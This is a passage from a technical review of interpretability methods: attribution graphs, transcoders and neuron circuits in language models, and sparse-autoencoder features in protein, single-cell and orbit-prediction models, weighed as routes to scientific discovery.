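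3. They calculate the connections. With so much held fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum. If one earlier latent has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.2, and an error term adds 0.4, the contributions are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.4.
4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
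5. They group similar latents by hand. In a prompt about the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered, so the researchers treated the three as one. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.
6. They test the result by changing the groups' activations in the original model.

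The graph for 36 + 59 shows Haiku working along parallel paths. Some latents estimate the rough size of the sum. Others work out the last digit, including one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers reversed the latents for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. These results confirm that the paths are separate, but show that the graph describes only roughly what each one computes.

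The addition example also showed that labels can be unreliable. The researchers had taken a "6 + 9" latent to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on examples in ordinary text. They were able to correct the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most concepts can't be tested on every case.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic team reported that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is only a rough guide, because the team chose the prompts and judged the insight. Anthropic has released its tracing software, so others can now try the method. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

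### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention hides some of the most interesting steps. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model copied that word rather than another. The known explanation, which Kendiukhov describes, is an induction head, a circuit in which attention heads in two layers together find the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because B was the correct option, but not how it identified B as correct.

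This gap is serious for the biologist because the four key letters of a zinc finger are at different positions, and the model uses attention to bring them together. A graph might show that information about a cysteine came from three positions back without showing why the model attended to that position.

Error terms have no inputs, so any path that reaches one ends there. In one representative graph for the small model, researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through latents. Haiku refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Dictionaries work worst on unusual inputs like this one, and an artificial protein is also unusual.

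The graphs also show only active latents. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" latents that familiar names switch off. If the model answers a question because those latents were switched off, the graph omits that step unless the researcher already suspects it and adds the latents.

Finally, the substitute may reach the right output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that changing a latent had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects differed more in later layers.

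### Interference weights

One could try to read the weights between latents, which are the same for all prompts, instead of drawing a graph for each prompt. The direct weight from one latent to another is the dot product of the first latent's output direction and the second's input weights.

Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

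Their remedy is to take into account how active the source latent s is when the target t is active:

adjusted weight = weight × (average of s × t) / (average of t)

If the zinc-finger latent has a weight of 0.5 to a latent for membrane proteins, but the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. If it has a weight of only 0.05 to another latent, but always has an activation of 4 when that latent is active, the adjusted weight is 0.2.

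After this adjustment, many more of the game latent's connections made sense. But if one latent reliably switches another off, the two will rarely be active together, so the adjustment removes the connection even though it has a real effect. The adjustment also depends on the inputs used to calculate the averages. An artificial protein might activate two latents that natural proteins never activate together, and the discarded weight of 0.5 would then matter.

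Restricting the question to a narrow subject avoids much of the problem. Most weights among the latents active on addition were interpretable. For example, the latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for answers that end in 5.

### Circuits made of neurons

Building circuits from the network's own neurons avoids error terms, but earlier attempts produced much larger circuits than sparse autoencoders did. In work first released in November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce traced most of the difference to two technical choices. Many researchers had measured a layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap.

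In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on making verbs agree with their subjects, but reaching a faithfulness of 80% took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons.

The team also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Software found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any group except "state" altered the top answer. Like Anthropic's graphs, these circuits treat attention as fixed. Arora and colleagues also accept that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to read easily.

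Mateusz Piotrowski, who helped write Anthropic's tracing software, has since found that transcoders often learn features that match single neurons. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They called a latent a *neuron feature* if its input weights and output direction both closely matched those of a single neuron, with an overlap above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the transcoder's latents for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. Because these features are active so often, they accounted for 58% and 83% of all activations, respectively.

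The other latents seem less closely tied to what the network does. When the researchers trained a million-latent transcoder twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 latents appeared both times, and nearly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone scored equally well, while all the other latents together scored only 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contribution of the neuron features for arithmetic cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

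Transcoders were still better at picking out specific things. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent's strongest example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Gemma 3 4B had no neuron just for "red", but the transcoder had latents for it that combined a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units. Their results come mainly from transcoders that replace one layer at a time, and neuron features were rare in early layers, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic's graphs could have used neurons instead. It does mean that anyone who publishes a transcoder circuit should first check how much of it the neurons already provide.

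### Searching for groups without choosing the task

All these researchers picked a behaviour and then looked for its circuit. A biologist hoping to discover something would prefer to find the groups of neurons first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026). For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the most estimated influence on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected by chance, then used a standard algorithm to split the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

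They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts, measuring the change in the model's prediction by its KL divergence:

KL = sum of p × log(p/q)

Here p is each token's original probability and q is its probability after the intervention. If the model was certain of one word, a divergence of 0.2 means the word's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%. A community passed if removing it caused a divergence of at least 0.7, and if keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers caused a divergence of at most 0.2.

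One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing it gave a median divergence of 4.99, equivalent to a word's probability falling from 100% to 0.7%. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are almost always active, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053, equivalent to a fall from 100% to 95%.

With only these ten neurons left in the six layers, removing any one of the six changed almost nothing, because the others made up for it. Someone who switched them off one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Other communities depend on a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing that neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

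Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers on 3.3% of the prompts. Most of what they explain is fairly simple. Of the classified communities, 42% complete common phrases and under 4% retrieve facts or calculate. Shilov and colleagues note that their search probably misses many communities, partly because it looks only at the last token of each prompt.

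### From one prediction to every input

An attribution graph explains one prediction, and it is hard to combine several graphs into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Steps that look the same to a reader involve different latents in different graphs, and larger dictionaries made the latents even more specialised.

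Kowalska and Kwaśnicka borrow a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The explanation of the bracket circuit covers all three, and it correctly predicted behaviour on new kinds of input. Researchers know the parts of the "an" community and their joint effect, but they know much less about how the neurons act on one another.

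Suppose the biologist traces the model's computation on one protein and finds that latents for cysteines and histidines feed latent 4,071. In the next protein, the model might activate the same latent by recognising the protein's family. To claim a general mechanism, the biologist would have to say which proteins it covers, predict what happens when, for example, a histidine moves one position, and test this on families not used to find the circuit. Even then, the tests would cover only a sample of proteins.

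A claim about every input would have to account for all the connections of the circuit's units, including those that were idle during the tests. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, which a person could read in under an hour at one minute each. The bracket circuit has 1,500, including those of the parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account, and reading them would take 25 hours. In a transcoder with 10 million latents, interference gives almost every pair of latents in different layers a nonzero weight. At the same rate, one person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need about 400 million years to read the resulting 47 trillion or so weights.

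## What reading features has found in biology

Protein models are a good place to find out what reading features is worth. Biologists have annotated proteins by hand for decades, so researchers can compare a dictionary with thousands of expert labels. Reports of these comparisons often run together three results that need very different evidence:

- *Recovery.* A latent matches something biologists have already recorded, such as zinc fingers. A database is enough to confirm this.
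- *Filling a gap.* A latent is active on a protein whose database entry lacks the label, and the protein turns out to have the structure after all. A second database can often confirm this.
- *Discovery.* A latent leads to a fact that no biologist knew. No database contains it, so somebody has to run an experiment or collect new data.

Most of the published results are recoveries.

### Matching latents to a database

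*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024, later published in *Nature Methods*) set the pattern for later work. Simon and Zou used the smallest version of the protein language model ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer outputs 320 numbers for every amino acid. They trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents on these numbers, then compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of the protein database UniProt. Some concepts concern a single amino acid, and others are domains, parts of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long.

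The long concepts caused a problem. One latent is active on two positions in a domain of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It made no false identifications in the test, but it covered only 1.1% of the domain's amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore counted precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

precision = active positions inside the concept / all active positions

recall = domains with at least one active position / all domains

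F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The recombinase latent has an F1 of 1 with this version of recall, but would have an F1 of 0.02 with ordinary recall. A latent counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another.

An F1 threshold of 0.5 is less strict than it sounds. If a latent is active somewhere in every zinc finger, its recall is 1, and its F1 exceeds 0.5 when its precision exceeds one third. It can therefore get the label "zinc finger" even if nearly two-thirds of its active positions are outside zinc fingers.

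Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the 320 original numbers passed, covering 15 concepts. Simon and Zou call this strong evidence for superposition, but there are 32 times as many latents as original numbers. At best, 25% of a layer's latents passed, compared with 14% of the original numbers. The difference in concepts covered is more impressive.

Simon and Zou also call the 320 numbers "neurons". These numbers are components of the residual stream, not the hidden neurons that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues read in language models. The comparison is a good reason to use a dictionary on the stream, but it doesn't measure how readable ESM-2's hidden neurons are.

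The control is more convincing. Simon and Zou shuffled the values in each of the model's weight matrices and trained new dictionaries on the shuffled model. These had hundreds of latents for individual amino acids but none for the more complex concepts. So the model apparently has to learn something before a zinc-finger latent can appear, though not for a cysteine latent. This is a much clearer separation than Heap and colleagues found between trained and random language models.

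Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of its latents. In collagen, every third amino acid is a glycine, and three latents respond to this pattern. When the researchers raised the activation of these latents at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Raising latents that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. The test covers one simple pattern, but it shows that these latents influence the model's predictions, which matching latents to a database cannot show.

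### What a larger model adds

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They used 476 concepts and dictionaries of 20,480 latents for both the large and the small model. The ranges below cover two dictionary designs, top-k and Matryoshka, and the table omits some of the smaller categories.

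| Swiss-Prot concepts | Covered in the 3-billion model | Covered in the 8-million model |
|---|---|---|
| Domains (256) | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Regions (55) | 19–20 | 10–13 |
| Motifs (37) | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Zinc fingers (15) | 5 | 2 |
| All concepts (476) | 233 | 72–95 |

The larger model's dictionaries covered 48.9% of the concepts, compared with 15 to 20% for the smaller model's. Since the dictionaries were the same size, the improvement must come largely from the model.

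However, more than four-fifths of the covered concepts are domains. Coverage outside domains was only about 18%, and ten of the fifteen zinc-finger concepts had no matching latent. A latent can match a domain by recognising the family of proteins that usually shares it, but to match a motif, which may be only a few amino acids long, it has to pick out the right amino acids. The 48.9% figure therefore overstates how much a biologist can learn from these dictionaries about which amino acids are responsible for a protein's function.

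The coverage also depends on how researchers build and test the dictionaries. Simon and Zou covered up to 143 of 433 concepts with the 8-million-parameter model, while Parsan and colleagues, who used a different concept list and training method, covered at most 95 of 476.

Parsan and colleagues also tested what their dictionary keeps by using it with ESMFold, which predicts protein structures from the 3-billion-parameter model's representations. On 17 test proteins, ESMFold's average error was 2.9 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across) when it used only the model's last layer. The error was 3.2 with the dictionary's copy of that layer and 15.1 with no information from the model. The dictionary therefore keeps most of what ESMFold needs for these proteins.

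There is also some evidence that different networks learn similar latents. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* (2026) compares ESM-2 with ESM-3, which also takes protein structures as input. About 78% of the latents had a counterpart in the other model, compared with 14% in a shuffled control.

### Sixteen thousand descriptions

In 2026 Biohub, a research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released a newer protein model called ESMC. The largest version has 6 billion parameters, and its main dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. AI agents wrote the labels, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*. According to its *ESMC SAE Overview*, Biohub has also applied the dictionary to the 6.8 billion proteins in its ESM Atlas, so a biologist can look up latents without running the model.

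Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, report that the agents described every latent and sorted them into 14 categories. The two largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 latents) and binding sites for other molecules (2,984). Eleven named categories account for all but 271 latents. By comparison, Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of InterPLM's latents across layers.

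Agents should be able to describe more latents in free text than with a list of database concepts, because free text is more flexible. But when nearly every latent has a description, it is hard to see which descriptions fit badly, and a biologist looking for unknown structures should start with those latents.

A single dictionary entry may also need more than one description. Goodfire fitted a dictionary to the same layer of ESMC and plotted the amino acids that activate each of 24 entries. Most plots have a dense middle and a few separate arms, which Goodfire labels individually. Goodfire warns that the labels describe what occurs together and are "not causal claims".

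Hu and colleagues tested whether Biohub's latents can predict what an enzyme does. They took 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 subclasses, described each by its 64 strongest latents and trained a simple classifier on four-fifths of the enzymes. The classifier assigned 78.9% of the remaining enzymes to the right subclass, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard program that searches for similar sequences. Including the strength of each latent raised the classifier's score to 85.6%.

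BLASTp found a relative for 851 of the 974 test proteins and was right about 92% of those. The simple version of the latents must have been less accurate on the same 851, even if it got all 123 of the others wrong. The latents are more useful for proteins without a known relative. For those 123, the classifier's five best guesses included the right subclass 62% of the time.

In a harder test, the researchers removed a whole subclass from training and predicted only the broad class of reaction. Predictions from the latents picked the right one of seven classes 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier using three-letter stretches of the sequence and 14.3% for guessing. However, the main benchmark doesn't include an ordinary probe on ESMC's activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe might do as well or better.

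All these enzymes have known functions, so the results recover what biologists already knew. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but they found these groups by searching existing domain annotations for keywords, not by using latents. The candidates have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

### A chat model that folds proteins

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) looked for features in a different kind of model, RumiFold. They built it by training the language model Qwen3-8B to predict protein structures from its own activations and to answer questions about what the proteins do. RumiFold takes its input from the last layer of ESMC. As it predicts a structure, it stores vectors for every amino acid, which its answers depend on. Lu and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the stored vectors and on the ESMC input.

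Their rule for labels is stricter than InterPLM's because a latent gets a label only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than a control, an untrained dictionary of the same size. The last training stage in the table concerns the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do.

| Dictionary | Latents with a label | Domains and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
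|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained | 1.1% | – | – | – |

Biologists studying mechanisms most want to find an enzyme's active site, the small set of amino acids that carries out its reaction. RumiFold has fewer labelled latents than its input but covers more of these sites. One latent detects the histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96. However, 50 of the 69 active-site concepts have no dedicated latent, and most labelled latents detect a protein family or domain.

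Lu and colleagues attribute the extra sites to learning to fold. That is plausible, but RumiFold's ordinary training also includes a stage on protein functions and annotated sites before the Gene Ontology stage. The figure of 7 probably understates what ESMC has learned, because RumiFold uses only ESMC's last layer. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found an earlier layer considerably more informative about function. They also haven't switched any of these latents off, so the table shows what the latents match but not what RumiFold uses them for.

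### Why the known looks best

Every score so far favours latents that match what biologists already know. Suppose a latent is active once in each of 100 proteins that share a real structure, and nowhere else. The latent is equally good however many of those proteins Swiss-Prot lists as having the structure, but its score changes. If Swiss-Prot lists 40, the latent's precision is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57, so it counts as a match. If it lists 30, the F1 is 0.46 and the latent fails. If nobody has described the structure, the F1 is zero, the same as for a latent that represents nothing.

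This preference can affect the results before anyone reads a latent. Simon and Zou trained 20 dictionaries per layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot, so they would have chosen a dictionary with many textbook features over one with more unknown features.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, build known concepts into the dictionary. They train a classifier for each concept on annotated proteins and use its weights as the encoder direction of a reserved latent. The other latents are free to learn other things. This makes sense for controlling a model through familiar concepts, but finding a zinc-finger latent in such a dictionary is no surprise, because the researchers put it there.

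The databases are uneven. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main collection of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying motifs in the laboratory is slow. Biases in such collections carry over to the methods trained on them and the tests that use them.

A latent that matches no Swiss-Prot annotation isn't necessarily a discovery. One InterPLM latent responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate but biologists know well. Other unmatched latents may be narrow versions of familiar features or artifacts of a single training run.

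Simon and Zou had an AI model describe 1,200 latents and predict from the descriptions how strongly each latent would respond to new proteins. The median correlation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot. Many unmatched latents therefore probably respond to something that words can describe. But the AI model also received each new protein's Swiss-Prot information, so the result is weaker evidence about proteins that nobody has studied.

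### Filled gaps

Some of InterPLM's apparent errors turned out to be omissions in Swiss-Prot. Latent 939 is active on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label except one. Simon and Zou looked that protein up in InterPro, another database, and found the Nudix motif there. They filled in a missing label for a protein-cutting domain in the same way.

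These corrections are useful, and a program could search for many more. But the check works only if someone has already recorded the answer elsewhere. A curator would also want to know how often an unlabelled activation reveals a missing label rather than a false positive, which a few examples cannot show.

In a third case, one latent responds to bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these proteins, the latent is active next to recorded binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium. Simon and Zou propose binding sites at the corresponding positions in other proteins that have no such records. Biologists know this type of site, but its location in those proteins would be new, and Simon and Zou say the proposal still needs validation.

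### The search for something new

RumiFold provides the case closest to a laboratory test, although the experiment came first. Biologists didn't know what reaction the human protein TMEM68 carries out until 2023, when two groups showed that it makes a type of fat. The protein stops making this fat if the histidine at position 130 is changed. Lu and colleagues kept TMEM68 and its relatives out of RumiFold's training on functions and sites. When the model predicted the protein's function, 11% of its attention fell on that histidine, more than on any of the other 323 amino acids. Erasing what the model had stored at that position lowered the probability that it would identify TMEM68 as an enzyme from 85% to 65%. Erasing any of 24 other positions made almost no difference.

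Lu and colleagues say this is not a discovery, since a comparison with related enzymes identifies the same histidine. They chose the protein because the answer was already known. Across 369 enzymes, the model's attention found annotated sites only about as well as a measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried in the protein.

RumiFold has also suggested that the mouse version of DORIP1, a protein that binds a dopamine receptor, may cut other proteins, but nobody yet knows whether it does. The prediction depended mostly on a cysteine at position 57 and less on a histidine at position 265, which are close together in the predicted structure. However, the model's separate function classifier gave this activity a low score. A laboratory could test the prediction by making the protein, checking whether it cuts anything and then replacing the cysteine.

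Several other studies stop at the same point. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* uses a dictionary to study what keeps nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, stable in heat. It recovers known stabilising features and proposes amino acids whose role nobody had characterised. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that latents that help predict a property but match no known function may belong to unknown mechanisms. In an MIT News report on another set of protein dictionaries, one of the researchers describes learning new biology from inside the models as something for the future.

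ESMC's laboratory successes come from protein design. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that ESMC's companion model, ESMFold2, produced proteins that bind five disease targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the binding. This is a strong result for the model, but it isn't evidence for reading features, because the designers didn't need to know what any latent meant.

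In 2025, the Arc Institute and Goodfire reported finding latents in the DNA model Evo 2 for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists already knew about both. In early 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they described as a new class of marker for the disease.

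The Alzheimer's result is the strongest candidate for a discovery, but its support is statistical. The researchers checked whether fragment length also helped to identify the disease in a separate group of patients. That is the right first test for a marker, which only has to predict the disease. The test doesn't explain why the disease would change the fragments, and it isn't a laboratory confirmation. Nobody in any of these cases read a new biological fact from a model's features and then confirmed it in the laboratory.

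### Models of single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are trained on measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Biologists would like to use these models to find out which genes regulate which others. Both models use attention to combine information about different genes, so a natural idea is to treat strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

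But genes can rise and fall together without either controlling the other, for example because a third gene controls both. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested the idea on experiments in which researchers had turned genes down one at a time. The task was to predict which other genes would change. The score is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

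| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
| Ordinary correlation between the two genes | 0.703 |
| How much the second gene's activity normally varies | 0.881 |

The best method in the table does not use information about which gene the researchers turned down. Presumably, genes whose activity varies a lot are likely to change in any experiment. Adding attention as an input alongside simple facts about each gene did not improve the prediction, even with about 560,000 gene pairs to learn from.

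Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known regulatory links, then switched off the top 50. The prediction score fell only from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. So this prediction does not depend on the heads that best match known regulatory links.

Some results favor attention. In retinal cells, it clearly beat correlation, by 0.748 to 0.658, although the variability of single genes did better still, at 0.866. Computing attention separately within groups of similar cells also recovered up to 1.85 times as many known regulatory links. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, predicting which genes will change is a different task from identifying which genes directly control them, so failure at the first doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing about the second.

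Attention may be the wrong place to look. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines the residual streams of both models instead, using dictionaries with more than 107,000 latents across 30 layers. The latents show organised biological knowledge, an improvement on the attention results, but still little about regulation.

Single-cell foundation models may not have learned gene regulation. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a separate study in which these models did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of changing a gene. If a model can't predict these effects, no way of reading it will recover the mechanism behind them.

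A better case for dictionaries comes from *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024). In the model multiDGD, trained on bone marrow cells, one latent follows the development of red blood cells. Raising it in immature cells changed the model's predictions of gene activity, including for genes involved in gas transport. This is another recovery of known biology, but it includes a test of what the latent does in the model.

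Schuster also trained a network on simulated cells, for which the true causes of gene activity were known. The latents recovered the measured gene activities, and the variables directly behind them, almost perfectly. The original causes, several steps further back in the causal chain, had no latents of their own, and dictionaries recovered them no better than older methods such as principal component analysis.

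## From a readable network to scientific knowledge

Schuster could tell that the original causes had no latents of their own only because the cells came from a simulation. Planetary orbits offer the same advantage, because physicists have known the law behind them since 1687. A network that predicts orbits well may have learned that law or something else that gives nearly the same predictions.

### A network trained on orbits

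In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict positions also learns Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens. A transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, it explained over 99.99% of the variance. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error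 from assuming that the planets don't move.

In Newton's theory, what happens next depends only on the *state* of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that works from the state should therefore quickly learn other quantities that depend on it. Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the network further, not by reading its activations, because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. The test works as follows:

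1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of its components, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Train a copy of the network on those 100 examples.
3. Repeat this for 100 invented quantities, which gives 100 copies.
4. Check whether the copies treat new orbits alike when their states are similar and differently when their states differ.

The network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

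Vafa and colleagues then asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They trained the network on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't even contain the distance. When a very simple method received the true state and copied its answers from the two most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information, and the search was able to find the law.

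The same study suggests that networks instead learn what their training task requires. Networks trained on the board game Othello chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When researchers had one of them reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but its board still implied the right set of legal moves, which was all its training had required. In a simpler test, networks tracked an object moving along a short line of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads. The networks did well with two positions and worse as the number rose to five.

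These failures were partial. A transformer trained on Othello games had learned a good deal about the board, though not all of it. It could then learn to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without that training.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* objects to the term "foundation model" in the study's title, because the term normally refers to large models trained on broad data. The objection is fair and limits how far the result generalises. Training a network only on orbits does little to favour a law that also covers tides and falling apples.

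### Did the test erase the answer?

A more serious objection is that further training changes the network, so it may destroy what the researchers want to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network, using 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
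|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Vafa and colleagues used the last method. Every star in the retraining examples had the same mass, so the network could do well on them without using much of what it had learned earlier. After retraining, its activations contained less information about speed and distance, but just as much about mass. If a network no longer represents distance, its outputs can't follow a law that depends on distance.

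Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied a network that predicted simulated supernovae badly. A weighted sum of its activations hardly correlated with the energy of the gas. The correlation was 0.71 after they retrained the whole network, so the network must have learned about energy during the test.

So the result of Vafa and colleagues does not show that the original network lacked information about force. Even if the network has that information, it may not use it to predict orbits. The positions and masses determine the force, so the activations may contain it as a by-product. A direct test would be to change the activations along the force direction and see whether the predicted orbit bends as the new force requires.

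The formulas that Internò and colleagues extracted are weaker evidence than they look. For a turbulent gas, they found that energy is about 1.48 times pressure; the true factor is 1.5. But the network received the pressure as an input, and they had fitted the weighted sum to energies calculated with the factor 1.5. The result therefore shows little more than that the network keeps the pressure in a readable form. For a red supergiant star, the formula had an extra term that grows with the square of the gas's speed, which they interpret as a correction for kinetic energy. Internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion by definition, so the term could equally be an error that happens to have the right units.

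### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's design in *From Kepler to Newton*. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins until training brings them together. Training had only partly done this in the network that Vafa and colleagues released. The best weighted sum of the numbers in a bin's vector explained 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor map makes it hard to learn a law about distance. Using fewer bins helps. In a simplified version of the task, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

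Liu and colleagues then gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. This improved the predictions, but the network still didn't represent force precisely. It did so only when they limited its input to the last two positions.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δt,

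next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the Sun. The formula gives the next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The two positions directly supply everything the formula needs except the acceleration, so the network has to learn how acceleration depends on distance. With 100 positions, the network can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

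The activations fit this explanation:

| Positions the network can see | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

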